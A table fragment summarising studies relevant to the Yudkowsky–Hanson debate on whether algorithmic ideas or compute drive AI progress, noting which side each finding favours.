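| Time swap with solvers | Twenty years of algorithms helped about as much as twenty years of hardware | Yudkowsky on methods against hardware; neither on the number of ideas |
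| Time swap with the 1989 network | Several newer methods together cut errors by 60 percent | Yudkowsky on methods against hardware; Hanson on the number of ideas |
| Swapping recipes and text (Patel and Han) | Newer text saved 12 times the compute, newer recipes 3.7 times | Hanson, mainly because many groups improved the text |
| Comparing labs (Mertens and colleagues) | Compute explains 80 to 90 percent of differences at the frontier | Hanson on secret advantages; neither on shared ideas |
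| Length of program | About 8,000 lines match GPT-2 | Yudkowsky on design, if the training text doesn't count |
| The 2023 bet | Other systems matched GPT-4's performance; between zero and three later ideas pass the threshold | Undecided |
| Inventing a training method (Owen and Bye) | Agents reached 15 and 2 percent of the human method's gain | Undecided |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss (Cotra and Denain) | Loss has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026, with compute and methods unpublished | Undecided |
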